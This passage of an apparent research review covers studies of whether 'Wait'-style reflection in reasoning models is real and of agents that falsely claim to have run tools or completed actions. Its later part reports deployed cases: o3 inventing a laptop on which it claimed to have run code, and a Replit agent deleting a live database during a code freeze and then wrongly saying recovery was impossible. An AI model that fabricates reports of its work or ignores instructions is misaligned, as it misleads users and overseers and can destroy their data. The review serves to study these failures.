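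The ban can remove reasoning from a model's response, and models can get around it by using words from other languages, as one video question shows. The question was how a pendulum's energy changes, ignoring friction, when a woman adds something to her experiment. Without the ban, QvQ weighed the options, wrote "Wait a minute", brought up the conservation of energy and answered that the energy stays the same. With the ban, it described the video and gave the same answer, but said nothing about how the energy would change. This response contains hardly any reasoning, though Wang and colleagues present it as more direct reasoning. It also includes the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish word for "other", all of which the ban covered only in English.

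*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests a narrower ban. It reports that a model tends to give "wait" a lower probability when it goes on to reaffirm what it has already said than when it starts other kinds of reflection. Blocking "wait" only when its probability was low shortened the output and preserved accuracy. As with the broader ban, the model could still use other words to introduce reflection when it needed to.

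### Adding "Wait" when a model tries to stop

Slightly earlier, in January 2025, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite intervention, adding a hesitation word. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, then controlled how long it reasoned using a technique they call budget forcing. If the model goes over a limit, the program inserts the marker that ends its reasoning. If the model starts to end its reasoning too soon, the program suppresses that marker and appends "Wait", as *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes it. Forcing the model to continue raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two of the 30 problems.

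Later work found less benefit in the technique. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examined cutting solutions short and forcing the model to continue separately, and found that most of the apparent relation between longer reasoning and higher accuracy came from cutting solutions short. A model that has to answer early gets more problems wrong, whether or not it has learned from reasoning traces. When Wu forced s1 to continue, its accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, because the model kept changing its answer to the same problem. Wu then appended "Wait" to the answers of four other models on AIME 2024.

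| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B changed 27 of its 90 answers after the first "Wait", for a net gain of one correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 often wrote that it would re-check, but 86.7% of its responses to the second "Wait" were word-for-word copies of its responses to the first.

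Some of the early gain from forced continuation may also be luck. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that repeated prompts to wait raised accuracy at first, then lowered it. The paper attributes much of the initial rise to more varied answers, some of which happen to be right, and finds that a majority vote over several separate chains makes better use of the same computation. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3.5-4B that training had limited to about 4,000 tokens. Removing the model's end-of-reasoning marker and appending "Wait" made it write more, but the extra text did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning.

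### Altering one step at a time

Banning hesitation words affects a whole solution at once. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the answer depends on each step. The researchers cut the reasoning off after a step, added the words "The final result is", and recorded the probability the model assigned to its original final answer. They then repeated this after shifting the numbers in the step by 1, 2 or 3, or after deleting the step if it had no numbers.

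An unaltered answer doesn't prove that the step did nothing, because earlier steps may contain the same information. They therefore ran the comparison a second time with the numbers in all earlier steps altered too:

necessity = P(answer, step intact) − P(answer, step altered), with earlier steps intact

sufficiency = P(answer, step intact) − P(answer, step altered), with earlier steps altered

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

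Suppose that altering a check lowers the probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are sound, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. The check has little effect on the answer when the earlier steps are sound, but a large effect when they are wrong. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call a step decorative when its score is 0.005 or less.

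The tests covered eleven models with between 1.5 billion and about a trillion parameters, mostly on mathematics. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one problem, a model found that the side of an octagon was 4.142 inches, which rounds to 4.14. It then wrote "Wait", worked out the number to more decimal places and got 4.14 again. Every step of that check scored below 0.005.

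Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, so the score does pick out text the model can do without. (Training a 30-billion-parameter model on its own shortened solutions also kept its accuracy on MATH at 88%. The paper says this cut the reasoning by 66%, but a fall from 732 to 488 tokens is a third.)

Models also sometimes failed to use correct checks in their reasoning. The researchers collected cases in which the earlier steps contained errors and a later check was correct, but the model still gave a wrong answer. They steered the model's internal state along a direction calculated from high-scoring and low-scoring steps. At the most effective layer, this led the model to the right answer in about 51% of these cases. The figure comes from selected failures, and the paper doesn't compare it with the effect of a random change to the internal state.

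*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* includes one test outside mathematics, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Since these contain few numbers, GPT-5 altered the steps instead, for example by changing "bookstores" to "train stations" in an explanation of where to find magazines. Most steps again scored low and a few scored high. The steering direction from mathematics also worked on these questions, so whether a model uses a step may depend on something common to its reasoning across subjects.

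*Thought Anchors* (2025) seems to contradict Zhao, Sun and colleagues on hesitation. It tests a sentence by having the model write that part of the reasoning again and continue to a new answer. In two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, sentences that made plans or dealt with uncertainty affected the outcome more than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. The difference in method can explain this. Zhao, Sun and colleagues demand an answer straight after the step, so they measure only its direct effect. A sentence such as "Wait, that might not cover the whole area" contributes no number, but it can change the reasoning that follows.

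That influence isn't always helpful. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to logic problems whose premises contradict ordinary facts. Sentences about facts and uncertainty had a lot of influence because the models kept struggling with the conflict. When the prompt had the models first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, planning and deduction became more influential instead, and accuracy rose.

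### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

If a model has settled on its answer before it writes "let me reconsider", the reconsideration may have no effect on the answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut reasoning traces after every sentence and forced an answer each time, starting before the first sentence. These are the shares of questions on which the answer never changed, ignoring changes that lasted only a few sentences.

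| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 73.1% | 63.6% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 23.5% | 37.5% | 14.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 80.2% | 97.3% |
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 100% | 96.1% |

Reasoning thus changed most answers in mathematics and almost none when the model had to choose a tool. On three harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, answers changed more often, but 32% to 67% of the reasoning still came after the last change. An answer that never changes may have been wrong from the start, so these figures don't distinguish unnecessary reflection from reflection that failed to correct an error.

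Forcing an answer interrupts the model. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) also trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal states, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify where the model committed to an answer in its visible reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and from GPQA-Diamond.

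On MMLU-Redux, the probes could often identify the final answer almost at once, long before the text indicated it. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer became clearer from the probes and the text together. Boppana and colleagues measure the gap between the rates at which the two improve, so 0 means they improve at the same rate. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227. This difference between recall and longer reasoning fits another result from Zhao, Hooi and Ng, who found that turning on GPT-5's reasoning added 21 points on SimpleQA and 50 on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts.

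Boppana and colleagues then looked at where R1 hesitated. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues write in the abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts, which overstates a difference of about two to one. Still, R1 does seem to hesitate more when its answer is less settled. It is unclear whether the words come before or after the internal change, since the order varied with the model, the benchmark and the length of text examined.

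Individual traces show both kinds of hesitation. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% on the same option. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. R1 then noted the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

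A model's reasoning may also support a decision that researchers have changed. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal state whether it would call a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Steering that state reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning then often supported the new decision instead of opposing it.

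### When a marker is only style

Adding "Wait" can help while removing it does little harm, because the word can be enough to start a useful check without being necessary for one. Adding it often started a useful check in Tsui's ordinary chat models, reducing the average blind spot by 89.3%, since those models tended to stop after a planted error that they could correct. When "Wait" is removed, a reasoning model that checks by habit can start a check with another word, or in another language. Adding one more "Wait" did nothing for the distilled 32-billion-parameter model in Wu's test, presumably because it had already done whatever checking it could before it stopped.

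So a word can be dispensable even though the check that follows it is not. To call the marker itself mere style, one would have to catch a model about to write it while its current answer is wrong, and let it continue many times with and without the word:

effect of the marker = share repaired with the marker − share repaired without it

If the difference is zero, the word is only stylistic. If it stays zero when the model has no other way to begin a check, the checking is only stylistic too. The test also needs a control that bans neutral words instead, and a second run on right first answers. None of these studies has done all of this, in mathematics or any other domain. NoWait comes closest, but Wang and colleagues report final accuracy without separating wrong first answers from right ones.

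Outside mathematics, the results so far are mixed. The losses on GPQA-Diamond suggest that some of the banned words help with science questions, although the ban on ordinary words may have caused the losses instead. R1's repeated review of the options for "New World Order" looks stylistic, but that is a single trace. For factual recall, the closest result still comes from Zhao, Hooi and Ng, who found no clear gain from adding "Wait". The same word may therefore start a real check in mathematics but be little more than a mannerism in factual recall.

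## Controlled tests of agents that report actions they did not complete

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file reader, a database or a program that runs tests. The output of each tool call is added to the text the model works from, and at the end the model tells the user what it has done. This report can be wrong. In a simple example from *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test runner crashes and the agent writes that "the tests pass".

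Suppose the user had asked the agent to fix a bug and test the fix. A model trained to correct itself in mathematics would check its work by going over its reasoning again. It might reread the repaired function, trace it on a sample input and conclude, correctly, that the code works. Its report that it tested the fix would still be false, because no test ran. Unlike an algebra answer, which is right however the model reached it, the report is true only if the test took place. Only the crash message contradicts the report, so the model has to compare the report with the record of what its tools returned.

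When a model claims to have run tests that never ran, all four steps of a correction change. The model notices the error by comparing its report with the record of its actions, rather than by recalculating. It then has to locate the error in the report rather than in the code. It can repair the error by getting the tests to run or by withdrawing the claim. It also has to tell the user, who often sees the report but not the record and may have already released the code. If the model quietly runs the tests and fixes whatever fails, the user still doesn't know that the first report wasn't based on test results.

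Correcting a false report of a completed action should be easier in one respect than correcting a false birthplace, because the evidence is already in the model's context. The model only has to check that evidence, not recall a fact. Most research so far measures how often models fail to check, and very little tests whether correction training changes that.

### When the failure is in plain view

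Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark that tests only how a model reports a failed action. Each of its 100 tasks gives the model a user's request and a fixed record of a failed tool call, and the model writes the reply. Because the record is fixed, a model can't do well by choosing better tools or trying again. The tasks cover five kinds of failure: unavailable web pages and other sources, missing attachments, crashed programs, refused permissions and out-of-date data. Human annotators marked a reply as a false success if it claimed, without evidence, that an action, a check or the whole task had succeeded. Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 3,600 replies.

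Under ordinary instructions to be accurate and helpful, 22.8% of replies falsely claimed success, and 28.3% contained invented details, such as a quotation or number the model could not have seen.

Most of these errors occurred on tasks whose wording encouraged them. Four fifths of the tasks pressured the model by suggesting an expected answer, stressing urgency, forcing a choice or asking it to conceal the failure. For the first three models tested (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3), the rate of false success was 85.0% on the forced-choice tasks and close to zero on the neutral, urgent and expected-answer ones. Forced-choice tasks produced 102 of these models' 171 false successes, and requests to conceal the failure must account for nearly all the rest.

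So when a failure is visible and nobody pushes, these models almost always report it. A forced choice is a different sort of test. If the user demands "pass" or "fail" and nothing else, a model that writes "pass" may have read the crash message perfectly well and obeyed the format. Its fault lies in telling the user, and training that sharpened its ability to notice errors would do little about that. (Each kind of pressure also had its own set of tasks, so the wording may not be the only cause of the difference.)

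### When the failure looks like a success

A tool can also fail without reporting an error. For *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues wrote 1,024 questions about values in fictional internal systems, such as a bank balance, a stock level or a patient's blood result. The model has to call a tool, and the tool always returns something unusable. The tool reports an error in two of the eight failure types, while in the other six it reports success but the value is missing or unreadable, for example "#Zx!!" where the balance should be.

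A second model then judged the replies. It labelled a reply a fabrication if it stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support, and an unfaithful refusal if it withheld the value but gave a false excuse, such as having no access to account balances:

dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) ÷ all replies

The main results cover 688 of the questions. In the other 336, the user asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, and the judge tended to mistake truthful refusals for false excuses. On the 688, Gemini 2.5 Flash was instructed to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and 14.10% of its replies were dishonest (96 fabrications and one false excuse).

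| What the tool returned | Status the tool reported | Dishonest replies, out of 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0 |
| Timeout | Error | 0 |
| Response cut off before the value | Success | 3 |
| No data | Success | 7 |
| Required field missing | Success | 12 |
| Outdated information | Success | 16 |
| Corrupted value | Success | 20 |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | Success | 39 (45.3%) |

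The split between the two statuses is unusually clear for this field, but the 45.3% needs careful interpretation. Sethi and colleagues count a reply as a fabrication if it repeats the unusable text as though it were the answer. "The current balance is #Zx!!" misleads a user much less than an invented $4,182.30, and the two worst failure types are the ones that leave some text to repeat. Because the published rates don't separate repetition from invention, it is safer to read them as showing how often the model passed on a useless result without comment.

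An agent that repeats an error message detects little itself, because the tool has already reported the failure. The agent has to judge for itself whether an action was completed if the tool's status is misleading, as when a test runner exits normally after finding no tests to run.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found the same pattern in longer tasks with real files and databases. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks and made one chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of the 2,100 runs with a failed call, and in 38.3% of those where the fault returned partial data. In one case, a file reader returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true figure was $48,750. The agent did read the file and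 add the numbers it received, but it falsely claimed to have covered every row.

Kaynar and colleagues also kept the task and the failing call fixed and changed only what the call returned. Partial data led to false answers in 35.2% of runs, and an explicit statement that the data was unavailable led to them in 16.0%. The agents seldom stopped to question what they received. In 554 of the 609 runs where a call returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. (The label of fabrication covers any wrong value the agent asserts, so some ordinary slips in arithmetic probably count too.)

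### Answers written before the tool has run

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, April 2026, since revised) found the widest range of rates. It compared 13 models on simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools, and counted runs in which the final answer reported a tool's result even though no tool had returned anything. These are the figures for nine of the models.

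| Model | Runs | Runs with no tool call | Runs with a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 126 | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 200 | 190 | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 12 | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 120 | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 30 | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 28 | 10.5% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 6 | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 2 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0% |

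Part of the cause is the harness, the software that passes text between a model and its tools. A model was supposed to write a tool request and wait for the output, but nothing made it stop. It could write the request and the final answer together, including a temperature that no tool had supplied, and the harness accepted the answer without running the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no tool call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% when it used its native format for tool requests.

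Much of the range from 0% to 42.5% therefore reflects how each model handles one program's format. The models still falsely reported results they had not seen, but a harness that stopped the model after each request would have prevented many of these reports without any training. The rates are also lower bounds, since Gurram's rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

Gurram ran another experiment that comes closer to testing the skill in question. After an agent wrote its first tool request, the harness secretly changed one detail, such as London to Manchester, and the agent received the result for the altered request. An agent that compared this result with its original request could notice the mismatch and try again. Seven models solved 516 tasks without the change but failed 286 of those with it. In 157 of the 286 failures, the agent never repeated the request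 with the right detail.

Two of the seven models seemed unaffected, because they made so few valid requests that there was little to corrupt. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly used its tools, but an earlier version of the study reported that it had rejected 95% of the planted errors.

### Giving the model a way to report failure

Simple changes to the instructions removed most false claims in the two benchmarks that test only the report. Zhu and colleagues tried an instruction that prohibited unsupported claims and asked the model to disclose the failure. They also tried making the model fill in a form with four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action). Each model wrote 200 replies under each set of instructions, and these are the numbers of replies that claimed a false success.

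| Model | Ordinary instructions | Transparency instruction | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 6 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 59 | 39 | 0 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 53 | 41 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50 | 11 | 4 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 31 | 13 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| All six, out of 1,200 | 273 (22.8%) | 111 (9.3%) | 10 (0.8%) |

Annotators rated 98.8% of replies that used the form as useful, compared with 74.9% of replies under ordinary instructions, so the form did not work by making models refuse everything. The models could evidently distinguish what they had observed from what they hadn't, but had not been using that ability. This resembles Tsui's finding that the word "Wait" prompted corrections that models were already able to make.

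Sethi and colleagues got a similar result with a short instruction to write a line giving the retrieval status as either OK or FAILED before answering. Dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 replies improving and one getting worse. When the model was told only to verify the result, the rate was 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering, which the status line provides. That would also explain the forced-choice results, because a forced choice removes that alternative.

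Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents, and none told the model what to do when a tool fails. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine, the dishonest rate on a reserved set of questions was 28.29%. Adding the status line cut it to 6.09%.

Every task in both studies contains a failure, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would score perfectly, just as a model that retracts every answer has perfect recall. Neither study shows how often these instructions make a model report failure when it has succeeded, though Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The labels also have weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues don't report how well independent annotators agreed, and anyone could tell which replies used the form. Sethi and colleagues used a judge from the same family as the model it judged, and one person checked the judge's labels on only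 30 replies.

Instructions also helped less when the tool's output was plausible but incomplete. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value they hadn't obtained from a tool. False answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but rose from 38% to 40% on partial data, because an agent that doesn't detect missing data treats its answer as already following the instructions.

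They then added a monitor. A program checked whether the values in the answer appeared in the tool outputs and recomputed some totals, while a stronger model stepped in after visible errors. With the monitor, false answers fell to 10.8% and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. On partial data, however, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. When a tool returns only half the rows, a total computed from them agrees with its output, so the agent has to check that the data is complete as well as compare its answer with that output.

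### Reasoning models compared with others

If learning to reason taught models to check their reports, reasoning models should make fewer false claims. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4, the only agent they describe as a reasoning model, gave false answers in 5.5% of runs, compared with 18.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. In Gurram's study, the reasoning model o3-mini had a rate of 8.0%, lower than most of the models tested but higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano, which are not reasoning models.

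Rankings like these shift with the test. Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning training and made the most false claims of Kaynar and colleagues' four agents, yet it made the fewest of Zhu and colleagues' six. (They don't report whether the newer models in that group reasoned before replying.)

The figure for o3-mini is also weaker evidence about honesty than it seems. The model made four false reports in 50 runs, but it called a tool in 44 of those runs. It reported a result in four of the six runs where it had no tool output. When Gurram's harness changed a detail of the first request, o3-mini's error rate rose from 22.9% to 57.1%, about as much as DeepSeek-V3's. The test covered only 35 tasks, but it gives no sign that the reasoning model was better at spotting an output that didn't match its request.

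Even a large and consistent gap between the models would not show that reasoning training caused it, because the models also differ in size, age, general training data, practice with tools and training in honesty. Developers seldom describe all of these differences in detail. Isolating the effect of reasoning training requires comparing the same model before and after that training.

Changing whether a model reasons is a slightly closer test, because the weights stay the same. Kaynar and colleagues removed their agents' written reasoning, so the agents went straight to the next action. The share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6% to 45.5%), but false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Without reasoning, agents that would have reported a problem gave a wrong answer instead. Kaynar and colleagues suggest that writing out the reasoning gives an agent a chance to note that a result looks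 incomplete.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, got the opposite result with a different test. For each of 296 tools, they wrote questions that a model could answer only with that tool, then withheld it. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is to admit that the tool is missing. They used a judge model to count how often the tested model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

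| Model | Version | No tools available | Only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary → R1 distillation | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary → R1 distillation | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

Every figure went up with reasoning, although three of the four increases in the Qwen3 rows are small. Both studies may be right. Kaynar and colleagues' agents usually had some output to examine, and reasoning could help them find what was wrong with it. Yin and colleagues' models had no output to examine, so they could only use reasoning to plan an action and then, perhaps, continue as if they had taken it.

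### Mathematics training and invented tools

Yin and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing transfer directly. They trained a model without tools on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K and tested it at intervals. The training used GRPO, the same kind of reinforcement learning that Huan and colleagues used. As the model's math accuracy improved, it invented or misused tools more often in both versions of the test.

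That result is discouraging because it suggests that practice in mathematics may not teach a model to check its claims about tools. One plausible reason is that every GSM8K problem has an answer. The model earns no reward for pointing out that information is missing, so it may learn to always produce an answer.

Yin and colleagues think the reasoning itself is the main cause, based on a second experiment. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same tool-use tasks, one to reason before acting and the other to act directly. When no tools were available, the reasoning copy invented them 90.2% of the time and the other copy 41.4%, compared with 34.8% before training. But the reasoning copy also learned the tasks much better, with its reward rising from 0.22 to 0.45 while the other's reached only 0.28. It may have invented tools more often because it had learned more firmly that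 a question calls for a tool.

Telling the copy that reasoned not to use missing tools barely changed its rate of invented calls (87.5%). Further training that favoured honest admissions over invented calls lowered the rate to 55.8%, but reward also fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

These results do not measure self-correction. The GSM8K training rewarded correct answers but did not separately train the model to revise its answers, and the test measured whether a model invented a tool, not whether it later retracted the claim. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to correct itself in mathematics or code and then measured whether it retracts false claims about using tools.

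The benchmarks described above score the first report a model gives, so in their current form they could not answer the question, even with the right pair of models. To measure retraction, researchers would need to put a model's own false report back into its turn, as Yang and Jia did with factual answers, keep the tool outputs in view, and let the model continue. They would also need to repeat the procedure with true reports to measure how many the model wrongly retracts.

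### Training agents to recover from bad steps

Other researchers train correction on agents' own tasks. An early method, Yuan, Chen and colleagues' *Agent-R* (2025), teaches a model to revise a failing attempt partway through. According to the survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a tree search first explores many sequences of actions and collects good and bad ones. The model then labels each action in a failed attempt as good, bad or uncertain, and identifies the first mistake. These diagnoses supply the examples for further training, so no stronger model has to find the errors.

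In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) added tool errors to the training. They collected 24,510 real error messages from tools and planted the same kinds of errors in simulated environments, where nine models attempted tasks. When one attempt at a task succeeded and another failed, an analysing model identified the first mistake in the failed attempt, compared the two, and wrote a short rule for recovery.

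The model in training then continued from that mistake with the rule available. Dong and colleagues kept only continuations that completed the task, and deleted the rule from the stored examples so that the model would learn to recover without it. A final stage of reinforcement learning mixed runs with working tools and runs with faulty ones. These are average scores for versions of Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Five tool-use benchmarks | Benchmark with faulty tools and difficult users |
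|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 40.2 | 12.3 |
| *Agent-R*, as reproduced by Dong and colleagues | 40.1 | 11.2 |
| *Agent-Reflex* | 58.6 | 29.1 |

*Agent-R* made no difference here, though Dong and colleagues had to rebuild it because its trained model isn't public. *Agent-Reflex* did far better, but part of its lead under faulty conditions comes from being better at the tasks even without faults. On one set of customer-service tasks, faulty tools cut its score from 62.1 to 38.4, a loss of 38%, and the untrained model's from 26.2 to 14.1, a loss of 46%. This proportional advantage is real but much smaller than the scores alone suggest.

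*ToolRLA* (2026) deals with invented tools more directly. In about 5% of its fine-tuning examples, a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error that lists the valid ones, and then chooses correctly. The prompt also lists the tools at every step. After reinforcement learning, calls to invented tools fell from about 8% to under 1% on the paper's own test set. The 8% was measured after fine-tuning, when the model had presumably already learned from the recovery examples, so those examples alone can't explain the fall. As in Sethi and colleagues' easiest cases, the model also doesn't have to notice the mistake itself, because the error message identifies it.

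These methods train and score agents on completed actions. When a task can't be completed, an honest admission scores no higher than an invented result on a measure of task success, so higher scores don't show how truthfully the agent reports its remaining failures. Sethi and colleagues propose using their status line as a training target, which would reward honest admissions, but they didn't train any models.

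## False action claims observed in deployed and pre-release models

Zhu and colleagues' benchmark puts a failure into every task, so it can't measure how often models make false reports in ordinary work. Evidence about that comes from outside testers' pre-release evaluations, users' accounts of what went wrong, and developers' own measurements.

### A laptop that did not exist

In April 2025 Transluce, a research laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems, published its tests of a pre-release version of o3, then OpenAI's newest large reasoning model. o3 could not run code in these tests, but it repeatedly claimed that it had. When one user asked for a random prime number, o3 made up the steps it had taken to find one and then made excuses for the inaccuracies. SegmentFault, a site for programmers, summarises the findings.

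When a user asked how o3 had timed a program and where the code had run, o3 replied that it had taken the measurement outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers over. It described the machine, which did not exist, as a 2021 MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip and 32 GB of memory, running macOS 13.2 and Python 3.11.1, with no other heavy processes. A programmer who had run the code might answer this way, and o3 presumably learned the style from text written by such programmers.

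A challenge of this kind shows the model which claim is in doubt, so the model doesn't have to find the error itself. A similar hint was enough in Kumar and colleagues' remainder problem, where the model had a calculation to redo. o3 had none, and it defended the false claim with more false detail.

Transluce generated its examples automatically, with another model playing the user, and searched the transcripts with its own analysis tool, Docent. This method finds false claims efficiently but is poorly suited to estimating how common they are, because the conversations were designed to elicit them. Transluce also found the behaviour in o3-mini and o1, so it was not limited to one unfinished model. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the training teaches models to try different strategies and "recognize their mistakes", but it evidently did not stop o1 from claiming actions it had not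 taken.

Transluce offered several explanations but did not train any models to test them. Rewarding only correct final answers may teach a model to guess rather than say that it can't do something. A model trained with a code tool may also act as if it still has the tool when it doesn't. A third explanation, which bears most directly on retraction, is that OpenAI's reasoning models lost their private reasoning between turns. When a user asked how o3 had found a number, the number was still in o3's context but the reasoning behind it was not. o3 could have answered that it no longer had that reasoning. The loss would help explain why o3 defended its claims so badly, but not why it made them when the reasoning was still available.

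### The Replit database

In July 2025, a false report by a commercial coding agent nearly caused a user to lose his data. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no changes during a code freeze. Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted a live database anyway. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said the agent then fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. It also called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and admitted ignoring his instructions. The software engineer Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback despite the agent's advice and got his data back.

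The agent therefore admitted the deletion but gave false information about whether the data could be restored. A user who took the admission as a sign that the agent was generally honest might have given up on data he could still restore. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor that uses AI-generated summaries, describes the data loss as permanent, possibly because of the agent's false claim.

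The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this human-sounding explanation is not evidence of anything that happened inside the software. Lemkin published screenshots, so the case doesn't rest on his word alone. But it is only one case, and the language model, Replit's instructions and Replit's tools could each have contributed.

### How often OpenAI's newer models misreport their work

By 2026, developers were measuring false reports themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two secondary accounts of Anthropic's system cards give comparable figures for its models: Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the Claude Mythos Preview card. Lower figures are better throughout.

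| Behaviour | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention that the search tool was unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 1.6% |
| Falsifies data labels in a simulated research task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.17% |
| Receives a low-severity misconduct flag in simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.46% | GPT-6 Astra: 13.62% |
| Hallucinates when a request needs a tool it lacks | Claude Opus 4.6: 74.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 15.2% |
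| Summarises code dishonestly | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% |

In the search test, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than three quarters of the time at its maximum reasoning effort, so lack of time to think can't be the reason. (Zhu and colleagues' models, which included the related GPT-5.6 Terra, usually disclosed a visible failure when nobody pressed them, so the setup evidently matters a good deal.)

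The improvement is large by either estimate, but its exact size is uncertain. In the first version of the card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 10 times Astra's. The later figures of 77.8% and 1.6% make it almost 49 times. OpenAI had slightly changed the test in between, and when one rate is close to zero, a small change in it can greatly change the ratio.

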